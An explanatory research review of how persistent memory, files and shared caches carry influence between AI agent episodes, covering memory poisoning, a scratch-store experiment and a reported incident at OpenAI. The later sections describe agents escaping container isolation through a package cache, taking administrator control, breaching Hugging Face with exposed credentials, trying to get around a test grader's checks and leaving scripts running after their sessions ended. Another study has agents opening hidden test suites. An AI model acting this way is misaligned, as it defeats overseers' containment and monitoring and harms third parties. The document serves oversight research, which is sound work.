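# Persistent memory stores, files and databases as long-range causal channels in AI agents

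## How a stored note becomes a cause of later behaviour

Persistent memory in AI agents is information that an agent saves outside the model and that a later run, of the same agent or a different one, can read and act on. It can be stored as text notes, project files, database rows or cached downloads. Developers add it because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one run to the next, so an assistant without it would have to relearn a project's conventions each time. With memory, an agent's action today can originate in a run that ended weeks ago, and someone who studies only today's run will not find that origin.

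### Models, agents and episodes

A large language model is a function whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and returns a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the computation repeats. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can process at once, including standing instructions, the user's request and the model's own output so far. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes such a model as a stateless inference engine that maps prompts to responses, and an agent as a system that puts the model inside a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting.

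The program that runs the loop, often called the harness, gives the model tools. A tool call is model output in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file or send an email. The harness carries out the request and places the result in the context window, where it becomes input for the next step. An episode is one run of the loop, starting with a fresh context window, and is usually called a session in chat and coding assistants. A trace is the record of an episode, including its prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results.

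The simplest agents discard everything at the end of an episode. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state, points out that this makes safety work easier. If the current prompt is clean and the user or operator has authorised the current tool calls, the agent is well behaved, and the designer need not consider earlier episodes. These checks are no longer enough once retained information can influence or authorise the next action. The general name for that information is external state, which means anything outside the weights and the context window that an agent can write and a later episode can read. An entry is a single stored unit of external state.

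### Where agents keep things

An agent may save a scratch file, a to-do list or a set of half-finished results for its own use, but nothing forces a later episode to open it. By contrast, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads an instruction file named CLAUDE.md into the context window at the start of every session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a study of hostile instructions planted in such files, distinguishes these always-loaded files from documents that they tell the agent to consult, which enter the context only if the agent reads them. A sentence in CLAUDE.md can therefore influence every session, including sessions on unrelated tasks, while the same sentence in a document on coding preferences may go unread for months.

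A vector memory stores short texts, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a task arrives, it converts the request into numbers in the same way, searches for the entries whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model. This search can select badly. Ding and colleagues note that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because the search ranks it higher.

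Databases hold structured records, such as a support case that spans many sessions and several human operators, a list of open commitments, or a permission a user granted earlier. Some of these records can have an effect without entering the context window. For example, a tool can read an access token saved in an earlier episode and use it to make a call. If the token is still valid, the model sees that the call succeeded, even if its input includes nothing about where the token came from.

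Agents can also use a store as memory when nobody built it for that purpose. A package cache, for example, is a server that keeps copies of software libraries so that many machines don't have to download them again. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another used part of such a cache to leave messages for one another. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as background to a controlled experiment in which agents share a scratch store without knowing it. The paper classes both cases as stigmergy, a term from biology for coordination through marks left in a shared medium, first used to describe how termites build nests.

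### From a write to an action

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's test suite while the test server is down. The tests fail, and the agent saves the note "integration tests failing, skip for now" to a file. Three weeks later, in a new episode, the agent is asked to prepare a release. It reads a project memory that contains the rule "skip integration tests" and ships untested code. Notes in real systems go through the same stages.

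A note must first be written to memory. The model may choose to write it through a tool call, the user may ask for it, or a routine may update the memory files when the conversation ends. Gadgil and colleagues describe such routines as part of how self-improving assistants work. When a routine writes the note, a trace that ends with the agent's final answer does not include the write.

While the entry is in storage, a person may edit the file or another agent may save something under the same name, so the entry read in a later episode may differ from the one saved earlier. Many systems also consolidate memories, which means rewriting raw history into shorter entries, usually with a language model. In the example, consolidation removed "for now" and turned a remark about one Monday into a rule. The record of an entry's source is also often lost during consolidation.

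The read brings the entry into a new context window through automatic loading, a search or the agent's choice to open a file. The action comes last, and the entry may or may not alter it. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a case in which an agent read an entry but did not adopt it. Two agents with unrelated arithmetic tasks each saved an answer under the name "eighth_term", and the second agent's 77 overwrote the first agent's 52. The first agent looked up its result, got 77, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. Drawing on work on learned communication, the researchers note that a signal can carry information about its sender without changing what the receiver does, and that only an experiment that alters the signal can establish such a change.

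All of this can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also use the whole route. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store content that will later steer it as the attacker wishes. Gadgil and colleagues compare it with two kinds of attack on websites. In reflected cross-site scripting, the site returns hostile code to the visitor in its response to one request. In stored cross-site scripting, the site saves the code and serves it to later visitors too. An instruction hidden in a web page that an agent reads during one task resembles the reflected attack, but if the instruction is saved in the agent's memory, it resembles the stored one.

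### The causal graph across episodes

Within an episode, earlier tokens cause later ones. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formalises this by treating a language model as a causal model. The input tokens and one random number for each sampling step come from outside the causal model. Each output token is then determined by the input tokens, the output tokens before it and the random number for its step. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to actions. The agent's state is its current prompt together with the model's parameters. The action is a function of that state and noise, and the next state is a function of the old state, the action and further noise.

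To follow influence between episodes it helps to give the store a variable of its own. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), which is about learning the usefulness of individual memories, does this by separating the memory state, the subset that retrieval picks out of it, the query, the output, and the model's weights, which it treats as frozen. In that spirit, let M₁ be the external state when the first episode starts, M₂ the external state when the second one starts, and so on. For any episode k:

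trace of episode k = f(request, what the agent reads from Mₖ, weights, random draws)

Mₖ₊₁ = g(Mₖ, trace of episode k, changes made by anyone else)

The graph has no arrow from the first trace to the second. With the weights and the new request held fixed, the first episode can affect the second only through a write to memory and a later read, a chain called a cross-episode path. (If a developer trains the model on the recorded episodes, the weights change and become a second route.) An experimenter can test the graph by restoring M₂ exactly and giving the agent the same request. The range of things the agent does should then be the same whatever happened in the first episode, because M₂ already contains everything that episode passed on.

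An error can affect an agent's later behaviour through the user as well as through stored memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) plants errors in conversations with memory-equipped models and follows a wrong answer's effects on both the memory state for the next round and the user's next question. To separate these effects, the experiment gives the memory updater either the correct or the erroneous answer, and independently does the same for the component that generates the next question, which produces four versions of the later conversation to compare. In ordinary use, a user who believes a wrong answer on Monday and words Tuesday's request accordingly carries the error forward without any database entry recording it.

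Two terms from the theory of causation, intervention and counterfactual, often appear in claims that a stored note caused an action. An intervention sets one part of a causal system to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, an analyst could delete a note from the store, run the next episode fifty times and record the distribution of outcomes. A counterfactual is a claim about one past episode, such as what the agent would have done if the note had been missing and the random draws had been the same. To evaluate it, an analyst infers from the record which random draws are compatible with what happened, then recomputes the episode with those draws but without the note.

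*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals. The distinction matters in practice because, according to *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), different sampling mechanisms can produce the same token probabilities but imply different answers about which token would have appeared had the prompt been different. The probabilities are therefore enough to predict the average effect of deleting a note, but not to determine what the note did in a particular run. Counterfactual replay re-runs an episode or chain of episodes with one entry or write changed and everything else restored. It comes as close to a true counterfactual as the saved record allows. If the random draws were not saved, each replay is a fresh sample, and many replays together estimate the effect of the intervention.

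### What one trace, or one model, leaves out

A trace of the release episode in the example would contain the line "skip integration tests" and when it entered the context. It would not contain the Monday outage, the first wording of the note, or the consolidation step that turned the note into a rule, because these occurred in other runs or between runs, and the trace begins with an empty context window.

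Ding and colleagues propose that every stored item should include, alongside its content, fields for the authority behind it, the scope within which an agent may use it, its sources and transformations, and the decisions it later influenced. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracking evidence in agent runs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that if a system stored an entry without data on its source, an auditor can later examine only the entry's content. An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from and what it derives from.

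Within a single episode, Wang and colleagues also distinguish a "use" relation, meaning that a step took in an entry, from a "depend-on" relation, meaning that the step would have come out differently without it. A harness can log use directly. Testing for dependence requires replay, removal of the entry, deliberate fault injection or information-flow tracking, and even then the result is an inference. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of dependence, since a model may cite a passage it did not rely on or act on a memory it never mentioned. Wang and colleagues also separate causing an action from justifying it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, so a reviewer who checks whether an entry was good evidence for an action has not established whether the entry caused it.

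Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values the network computes between input and output), and the causal relations among them. It can help show whether an action depended on a note within an episode, because a researcher can alter the activations at the note's tokens and see whether the action changes. But activations are computed from tokens, so tracing the computation back leads only to the words of the note, which came from outside the model. The log ended at the same point. The weights may show that the model tends to follow notes, or to write them after a failed test, but they don't record that the test server was down on a certain Monday. If the same model wrote the note, a researcher could in principle study the writing episode as well, but only if someone saved that episode's inputs.

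Interpretability researchers have begun to raise similar concerns for their own reasons. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) remarks that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. When an agent has a memory, its inputs depend partly on what was stored earlier, so explaining its behaviour also means explaining how those inputs arose. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a perception error at step t that constrains reasoning at step t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and becomes a visible failure only at t+7. Methods that explain one component at one moment can account for each of those choices without explaining why the whole sequence failed. Zhu and colleagues add that existing tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. Their argument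 is methodological and not tested by experiment, and the sequence they describe fits within a single run. The failure would be even harder to explain if the steps fell in different episodes and the memory was rewritten in between.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) proves a sufficient condition under which a system can delete an agent's earlier reasoning, keeping only what the agent put into code, files and tool outputs, without changing the distribution of observable behaviour and final scores. The condition is that, at every point the agent can reach, the retained material alone gives the same probabilities for the next action as the retained material and the reasoning together. This result is useful for designing compression schemes, but applied to notes that pass between episodes, it also means that a file can carry forward the whole effect of the agent's reasoning after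 the reasoning has been deleted and any mistake in it can no longer be checked.

### Ten episodes that share one note

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that later episodes draw on the same stored entry. An agent writes a false claim into its memory with probability 0.6, and the claim survives consolidation with probability 0.9. Ten later episodes deal with matching tasks. If the claim is still in memory, each episode retrieves it with probability 0.5 and, after retrieving it, acts on it with probability 0.8.

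The claim is in the store with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it is there, a given episode goes wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and stays clean with probability 0.6. All ten stay clean with probability 0.6¹⁰, which is about 0.006. The chance of at least one bad action is therefore

0.54 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 0.54.

Each episode has a 0.54 × 0.4 = 0.216 chance of going wrong, but the ten episodes are not independent, because whether the false claim got into the store is settled once for all of them. Treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one bad action at 1 − 0.784¹⁰, or about 0.91, which is far too high.

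Both calculations give an expected 2.16 bad actions, but the shared cause concentrates them in fewer agents. Under the shared cause, 46 per cent of such agents never misbehave, and the rest misbehave in about four episodes out of ten. If the episodes were independent, nine agents in ten would misbehave, averaging 2.4 bad actions each. Under the shared cause, one bad episode also shows that the false claim is in the store, so the risk in every other matching episode rises from 0.216 to 0.4.

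With the same numbers, preventing the write or deleting the entry helps far more than blocking a single retrieval. Blocking the retrieval in one of the ten episodes lowers the chance of any bad action only from 0.537 to 0.535. Halving the probability of the original write halves that chance, to about 0.27, and deleting the entry before the first of the ten episodes reduces it to zero. An investigator who has only the trace of the one bad episode will naturally look for the fault in that episode, where a fix helps least.

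A team that tests an agent by starting ten trial runs from one copy of its memory has ten samples of how the agent reads and acts, but only one of what it wrote. Ten clean runs would be strong evidence that this store does not contain the false claim (the probability that it does falls below one per cent). They would reveal almost nothing about how often agents of this kind write false claims, so to measure that, the team has to repeat the writing stage as well.

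This simplified model assumes that the ten episodes are independent given the content of the store, and that none of them writes to it, but real agents do. An episode that acts on the false claim may save a second note that agrees with it, which makes the claim more likely to be retrieved later. Another episode may discover the error and correct the entry. Either change would make later episodes depend even more on earlier ones.

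### Readable, and easy to overlook

Stored state is arguably the easy part of the oversight problem. Because a note is text, an engineer can log every write, search the store for a suspicious phrase, compare versions and delete a line. None of this is possible with a belief spread over billions of weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents move work out of the model, counts this among the benefits of memory, since governance mechanisms can inspect and constrain persistent state. The causal graph also supports this view. If the weights stay fixed and the store is the only channel between episodes apart from the human user, a complete log of its reads and writes covers every route by which one episode can influence another, except those through the user.

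The record must be complete, and there are serious doubts that it is. Stores grow large, and few people read them. A search for the original words fails once a model has paraphrased them twice. Auditing has also received less research attention than storage and retrieval. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded for their survey, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 88 deal with auditing how an agent used it. The gap is wide, although the counts rest on the surveyors' own coding and they do not claim that the corpus is exhaustive.

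People log the channels they recognise, so they often fail to log package caches and scratch directories. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the store returned only key names and values, so an agent could not tell its own entries from other agents' by looking at them. The researchers could, because their software separately recorded every operation and the agent that performed it.

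## An experiment: four agents and a scratch store they did not know was shared

Nobody can re-run an incident like the one at OpenAI without the shared cache, but Abrahamsson and colleagues built a small environment where they could make that kind of change. In each run, which they call a world, four agents share one key-value store, where every entry is a name (the key) with a value attached. Each agent sees only its own task, its own earlier steps and their results, so a world amounts to four episodes running side by side. Two agents get self-contained arithmetic problems. The other two are paired, each with the input for one half of a computation whose final answer needs both halves.

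No prompt mentions other agents or sharing. Each prompt describes the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace", meant to avoid repeating intermediate work on long assignments. At each step an agent can list the keys, read one, write one or submit an answer. The prompt's instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" turned out to be very important.

### One world, step by step

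The paper prints every step of one world, in which all four agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-astra. Agent 0 had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and Agent 2 had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. C_A is 39 and C_B is 34, so the correct answer was 1326.

All four agents began by listing the store and found it empty. Agent 0 then saved 34 under the name C_B, remarking that nobody had supplied C_A, and agent 2 saved 39 under C_A. Both listed the store again and saw each other's keys. Agent 0 read C_A and got 39, while agent 2 read C_B and got 34. Each listed the keys once more and submitted 1326. This world took just under three minutes.

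In its trace, agent 0 reads the number 39 from what the prompt presents as its own scratch space. A reviewer with only that trace could tell that agent 0 had not written the number during the episode, but not who had written it or that it came from the digits of 659838. Access to gpt-6-astra's weights would not help either, because the software drew 659838 at random for this world.

### Three changes to the environment

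The researchers count a cross-agent read when an agent reads a key whose current value another agent wrote, and a joint success when both members of the pair submit the correct answer. They ran the three changes below in the original implementation and in one that a second researcher in the same group had rebuilt from a written protocol without seeing the original code. Where two figures appear together, the first is from the original.

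The first change made the store private. Every agent kept the same prompt and operations, but could now read, write and list only its own entries. With gpt-6-astra, joint success fell from 49 of 50 worlds in one implementation and 47 in the other to 0 in both. The agents still wrote in all 50 worlds and used the store more than before (6.2 operations per agent, up from 5.0). They checked it repeatedly, but the partner's value never appeared there.

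The private store removes the causal path from one agent's write to another's read and leaves the prompts and weights unchanged. Zero joint successes were to be expected, since an agent without its partner's half could only guess, but the result rules out a hidden leak, such as a clue in the task text. In the main study, joint success also never occurred in the 1,214 worlds without a cross-agent read. An earlier control removed the store altogether, but that also meant deleting the prompt paragraph that described it, so the private store is the better comparison.

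For the second change, the researchers deleted the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting" and left the store shared. Cross-agent reads by gpt-6-astra fell from 50 of 50 worlds to 1 of 50 in both implementations.

| gpt-6-astra, worlds out of 50 (original / rebuild) | A pair member wrote | Cross-agent read | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with the sentence | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
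| Private store, with the sentence | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Shared store, without the sentence | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private store, without the sentence | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The reason for the drop is visible in the step logs. Every agent in a pair listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and the partner's first write typically came one step later. With the sentence in the prompt, 99 and 97 of 100 agents listed the store again after that write, and all of them read the entry. Without the sentence, no agent listed the store again after its partner wrote, either because it had already submitted or because it kept working without looking again. The sentence also affected whether agents wrote to the store at all. Without it, about three quarters of the agents had a partner that never wrote anything.

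A developer would probably add or drop such a sentence without thinking much about it. But a team that tested gpt-6-astra without the sentence could conclude that its agents almost never pick up one another's work, and then deploy them with a prompt under which they nearly always do.

For the third change, the researchers put both halves into the store before the agents started, with no author attached. They tried this with four models, including Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 and Google's gemini-3.7-flash, which had rarely or never exchanged anything in the main study. All four found and used the values. The agents jointly succeeded in 48 to 50 of 50 worlds in the original implementation, and the rebuild had no more failures than that among the worlds it could score.

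### Written, seen and used

One agent's result can affect another only if the first agent writes it to the store, the second looks in the store afterwards, and the second then uses what it finds. The main study ran nine models from three providers, and its logs show which of these steps failed for each model. Here, a listing "shows" an entry if it returns a key that another agent wrote. The figures come from the original implementation and exclude worlds that the researchers could not score.

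| Model | Worlds | A pair member wrote | A listing showed another's entry | Cross-agent read | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| gpt-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 40 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 30 |
| gpt-5-nano | 49 | 49 | 46 | 45 | 15 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 49 | 34 | 27 | 26 | 12 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 96 | 30 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
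| gemini-3.7-flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reads sometimes outnumber listings because an agent can ask for a key by name without having seen it listed. Joint success is lower than the read count partly because a read by any one of the four agents counts, but joint success requires both members of the pair to be right.

The models differ mainly in the writing column, and the differences do not follow the providers' ranking of their own products. The small claude-haiku-4-5 wrote in every world, while the larger claude-sonnet-5 wrote in 9 of 50. The models hardly differed in what they did after seeing another agent's entry. Across both implementations, a listing showed an agent someone else's entry in 501 worlds, and a cross-agent read followed in 493 of them.

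The zeros for gemini-3.7-flash and gemini-3.1-pro-preview are poor evidence of restraint, because agents running on those models looked in the store in every world and never found anything another agent had written. When the researchers supplied the missing values, gemini-3.7-flash reached joint success in all 50 worlds. Supplying them also removed the need to wait and look twice, so the test does not prove that failing to write was the only obstacle. It does show that a model whose copies pass nothing to each other may still act on whatever another program leaves in the store. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that operators should rely on separating the stores rather than on a model's apparent restraint.

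### What a read does not prove

These results do not establish that the agents meant to communicate. The agents wrote about as often to a private store as to a shared one, which fits an agent keeping notes for itself. But the prompts were identical, so no agent could have known which kind of store it had. A test of intention would have to vary what the agents know about who can read what they write.

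The researchers also searched the agents' recorded reasoning for references to another party. Of 381 paired agents that made a cross-agent read, 21 had mentioned one, including a claude-haiku-4-5 agent that expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". In 20 of the 21 cases, the remark came before the agent had seen anyone else's entry, so the agent must have inferred from the task's wording that another worker existed. None of the 100 gpt-6-astra agents mentioned another party. A model's written reasoning is weak evidence, but here it does not support the idea that the agents were deliberately signalling.

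Some cross-agent reads are accidental. Before using the original prompts, the second researcher ran the experiment with their own task wording. In that run, gpt-5-nano made cross-agent reads in 17 of 50 worlds without ever listing the store. It had been saving results under names such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of its 76 cross-agent reads, an agent asked for a key it had written itself, but another agent had since overwritten the value. If we count only reads of keys that the reader had never written, the 17 worlds fall to 2. Joint success was zero throughout.

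Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest that operators log the author of every entry and monitor cross-agent reads, excluding these read-backs. That exclusion makes sense for detecting coordination, but operators who want to detect corrupted work should include the read-backs, because an agent that asks for its own number and receives another agent's cannot tell from the store's reply.

### How much survived the rebuild

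With the original prompts, the rebuilt environment produced the same broad pattern, but it lost a surprising amount of data to incorrectly formatted replies. Agents had to reply with a single object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the software dropped any agent that failed to do so twice in a row. A world did not count if the software dropped either member of the pair.

With the second researcher's own wording, the parser (the code that extracts the action from a reply) rejected any reply with text before the object. The model claude-haiku-4-5 often wrote a sentence first, and all 50 of its worlds were lost. A more tolerant parser would have accepted 308 of its 309 rejected replies. With the original prompts and a more tolerant parser, the same model lost no worlds and made cross-agent reads in all 50.

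gpt-5.4 lost 49 of 50 worlds in the rebuild even with the original prompts, because it packed several actions into one reply. It never did this in the original environment. The two implementations reached the models by different routes, so the researchers sent fifty identical gpt-5.4-mini requests both directly to OpenAI and through OpenRouter, the intermediary that the rebuild used. The direct route produced no replies with several actions, while OpenRouter produced seven in one batch and eight in another. They could not tell which part of the route was responsible.

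These losses can bias a result as well as shrink the sample. In the rebuild's main gpt-5.4-mini condition, about half of the rejected replies began with a write, so the software was removing agents that were about to store something other agents could find. Cross-agent reads occurred in 6 of the 29 surviving worlds, compared with 33 of 50 in the original.

The gpt-6-astra results are much firmer. Neither implementation lost a world in those conditions, and the researchers fixed the design and exchanged cryptographic fingerprints of it before collecting any data. The main study was less strict because most of the original's runs happened after its designer had seen some early figures from the rebuild.

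It is less clear how far the rates carry over to other tasks. Every agent in a world ran on the same model, the problems were short, and the task text gave both members of a pair the names C_A and C_B. Under the second researcher's wording, which let agents choose their own key names, gpt-6-astra still made cross-agent reads in 41 of 50 worlds but reached joint success in only 13. Some models, including gpt-6-astra, also ran with different reasoning settings in that phase, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

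### Termites and tuple spaces

Biologists met a similar puzzle in insect colonies. As Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, each insect seems to work alone, yet the nest looks planned. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed in 1959 that the insects coordinate through the nest itself. When one termite builds, it changes the structure, and that change triggers more building by the same termite or another.

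Theraulaz and Bonabeau also describe Smith's 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, each of which prompts the next. After the third stage, Smith made a hole in the funnel's neck. It resembled the hole that normally starts the process, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. Filling the agents' store in advance is the same kind of test, because the experimenter changes the medium but not the builder and sees whether the behaviour changes. The wasp was responding to its own earlier work. Heylighen's (2016) general definition of stigmergy in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* covers traces that prompt further work by the same agent or by others, so it includes both this case and an assistant's notes to itself.

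Computer scientists built such a medium on purpose. Gelernter's 1985 paper *Generative Communication in Linda* describes a programming language whose processes communicate through a shared area called tuple space instead of addressing messages to one another. A process adds a tuple, which is an ordered list that starts with a name. In Linda, agent 2 would have added the tuple ("C_A", 39). Any other process can then ask for a tuple with that name and either copy or remove it. The sender and receiver don't need to know each other's identity.

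They do have to agree on the name. In Linda the programmer arranges this. In the experiment the agreement came largely from the task text, which named the key used in 396 of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original main study. Gelernter also pointed out that one process can finish before the other is loaded. The experiment did not test this case, because the four agents in each world overlapped in time.

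### Files left by a different run

Destefanis and Aste (2026) came across it by accident in *When Agents Coordinate*, a study in which teams of up to sixteen Claude Code agents wrote small Python programs. Unlike the agents in the scratch-store experiment, these agents knew they had teammates and could message them. The study covers 1,902 team runs and logs every message, file read and file write made through the agents' standard tools.

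The researchers had not confined the agents to their working directories, and a later check found that the agents had read files well outside them. They opened the hidden test suite in 234 runs, another agent's private prompt in 129 and the reference solution in 77. In 18 runs they opened files left by a different run, and in 16 of those the files included a finished solution. The prompts contained no instruction to do any of this and no rule against it, and the agents openly reported what they had found.

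In 18 runs, fewer than one in a hundred, an agent opened files that an earlier team had left on the disk after finishing its work, though the agent had never exchanged a message with that team. These runs show a complete path from one team to another, but they establish only access. Destefanis and Aste did not re-run the 18 cases without the old files, so nobody knows whether a solution found this way changed what the later team submitted.

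The researchers repeated part of the study in a sealed environment, with 244 runs in which decoys replaced the test suite and the other agents' prompts. Agents opened the decoy test suite in 80 per cent of runs, although it contained only a placeholder. The main conclusions held, but teams with and without a named coordinator now did equally well. In one condition of the open environment, teams without a coordinator had succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 10 for teams with one. The researchers now attribute that gap to the lack of containment. Stray files may have contributed, but the seal removed several kinds of access at once, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

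The true number of such reads is probably higher than 18, since the log covers only the agents' tools for reading, writing and editing files and misses any file opened with a shell command. The researchers could estimate how many writes were missing because ten runs had produced a finished program with no logged write, but a missing read leaves no such evidence. A coding agent with a shell can read almost anything on the machine, so a log of its file tools can show that it opened another run's work but cannot rule it out. The scratch-store experiment did not have this problem, because its agents could reach the store only through operations that the software recorded.

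## OpenAI's package cache: notes that outlived the runs that wrote them, May to July 2026

OpenAI runs each episode of agent training or testing in its own container, a closed-off computing environment. In early 2026, many containers had no internet connection, but the agents still needed software libraries, so OpenAI gave them a package cache running JFrog's Artifactory. The containers shared this cache, and many used the same login. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had been exchanging messages through the cache broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

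Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report goes back to the spring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information, though they state that the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the history of May and June depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

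### From a stray file to a message board

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get out through the cache, failed, and left a file there as a by-product. The timeline at the end of OpenAI's report lists another such file from 20 April, so this one may not have been the earliest.

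On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, deliberately left a file. It had reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the database, and it wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI does not suggest that this agent had seen any earlier file. A day later, an agent in the same training experiment searched the internet for the same database. Both agents had tasks that depended on the missing database, which is enough to explain the second agent's search even if it never saw the note.

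In the earliest reads OpenAI reports, on 13 May, other agents exploring the cache found notes of this kind and began adding their own. The login that let them fetch packages also let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the cache, partly by using information from the notes left there.

OpenAI later found the same sequence elsewhere in its training records. An agent would write a note to a shared service, often as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that it was not alone, and start using the service to collaborate. Something similar happened in the scratch-store experiment, where agents that were apparently keeping notes for themselves ended up supplying them to one another.

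### What the staff saw

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the cache as a message board while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

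Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the cache down. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and preserved its storage. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp the significance of the messages. Staff built a new server to replace the compromised one, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the functions that agents had abused. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

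OpenAI first described this history publicly at a security conference in August. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who wondered why AI companies don't routinely "analyze the agent logs and traces". His point is hard to dispute as far as detection goes, because agents wrote openly about the board in their reasoning. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, but someone reading one trace at a time could plausibly have raised the alarm. Working out where the messages came from and what they led to took much more than reading individual traces.

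### A new server and two new boards

OpenAI told the investigators that the switch to a new server on 6 July had erased every message on the old board. After the switch, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Most of the agents that later used the board ran on an internal research model trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest, about a tenth judging by the traces OpenAI later supplied, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

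Many of the tasks may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck explored the cache and noticed files that other agents had fetched, so they learned of one another through ordinary downloads before any of them posted a message.

By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were communicating through the cache. At about 23:00, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 started another message board without knowing about the existing one. It wrote messages as the names of folders it created in the cache. In its first message, it asked for ideas about a flaw it could not exploit. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

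By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were looking for clues about how ExploitGym's automatic grader worked. Agents had read the paper that describes the test and expected the grader to check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check on their methods, which OpenAI's version did not include.

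Much of this influence passed between episodes that overlapped in time, as in the scratch-store experiment, but some reached later episodes. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, after the attack was over, agents on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the cache and used them to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues noticed a later wave of agents that rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method that the July agents had devised, but this wave fell outside the dates they could investigate.

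### What one agent's trace contains

PHASEONE10841 misunderstood its own part in these events. After its first message it saw a rush of others, and it concluded in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Its trace alone gives little reason to doubt this, but the traces of other agents show that they found its messages and then posted their own.

The search that led to the break-in is just as hard to follow from a single trace. At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and posted about it on the board. A little over a day later, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online and shared them on the board. It wrote in its reasoning that it had to report to "MARB". The investigators infer that an agent called MARB051 had probably given it the job. The trace of 38148c shows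 the search and the report, but the dataset that prompted the search appears in PHASEONE10841's trace.

The dependence is much clearer in another case, where an agent running on GPT-5.6 used a Hugging Face credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The request would have failed without a credential. Someone with full access to only GPT-5.6's weights could not have found out who had obtained that credential or how.

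Even a complete trace can omit some of an agent's writes. Several agents left scripts running that posted to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped, so their traces could not record these posts.

### Joining the board to the traces

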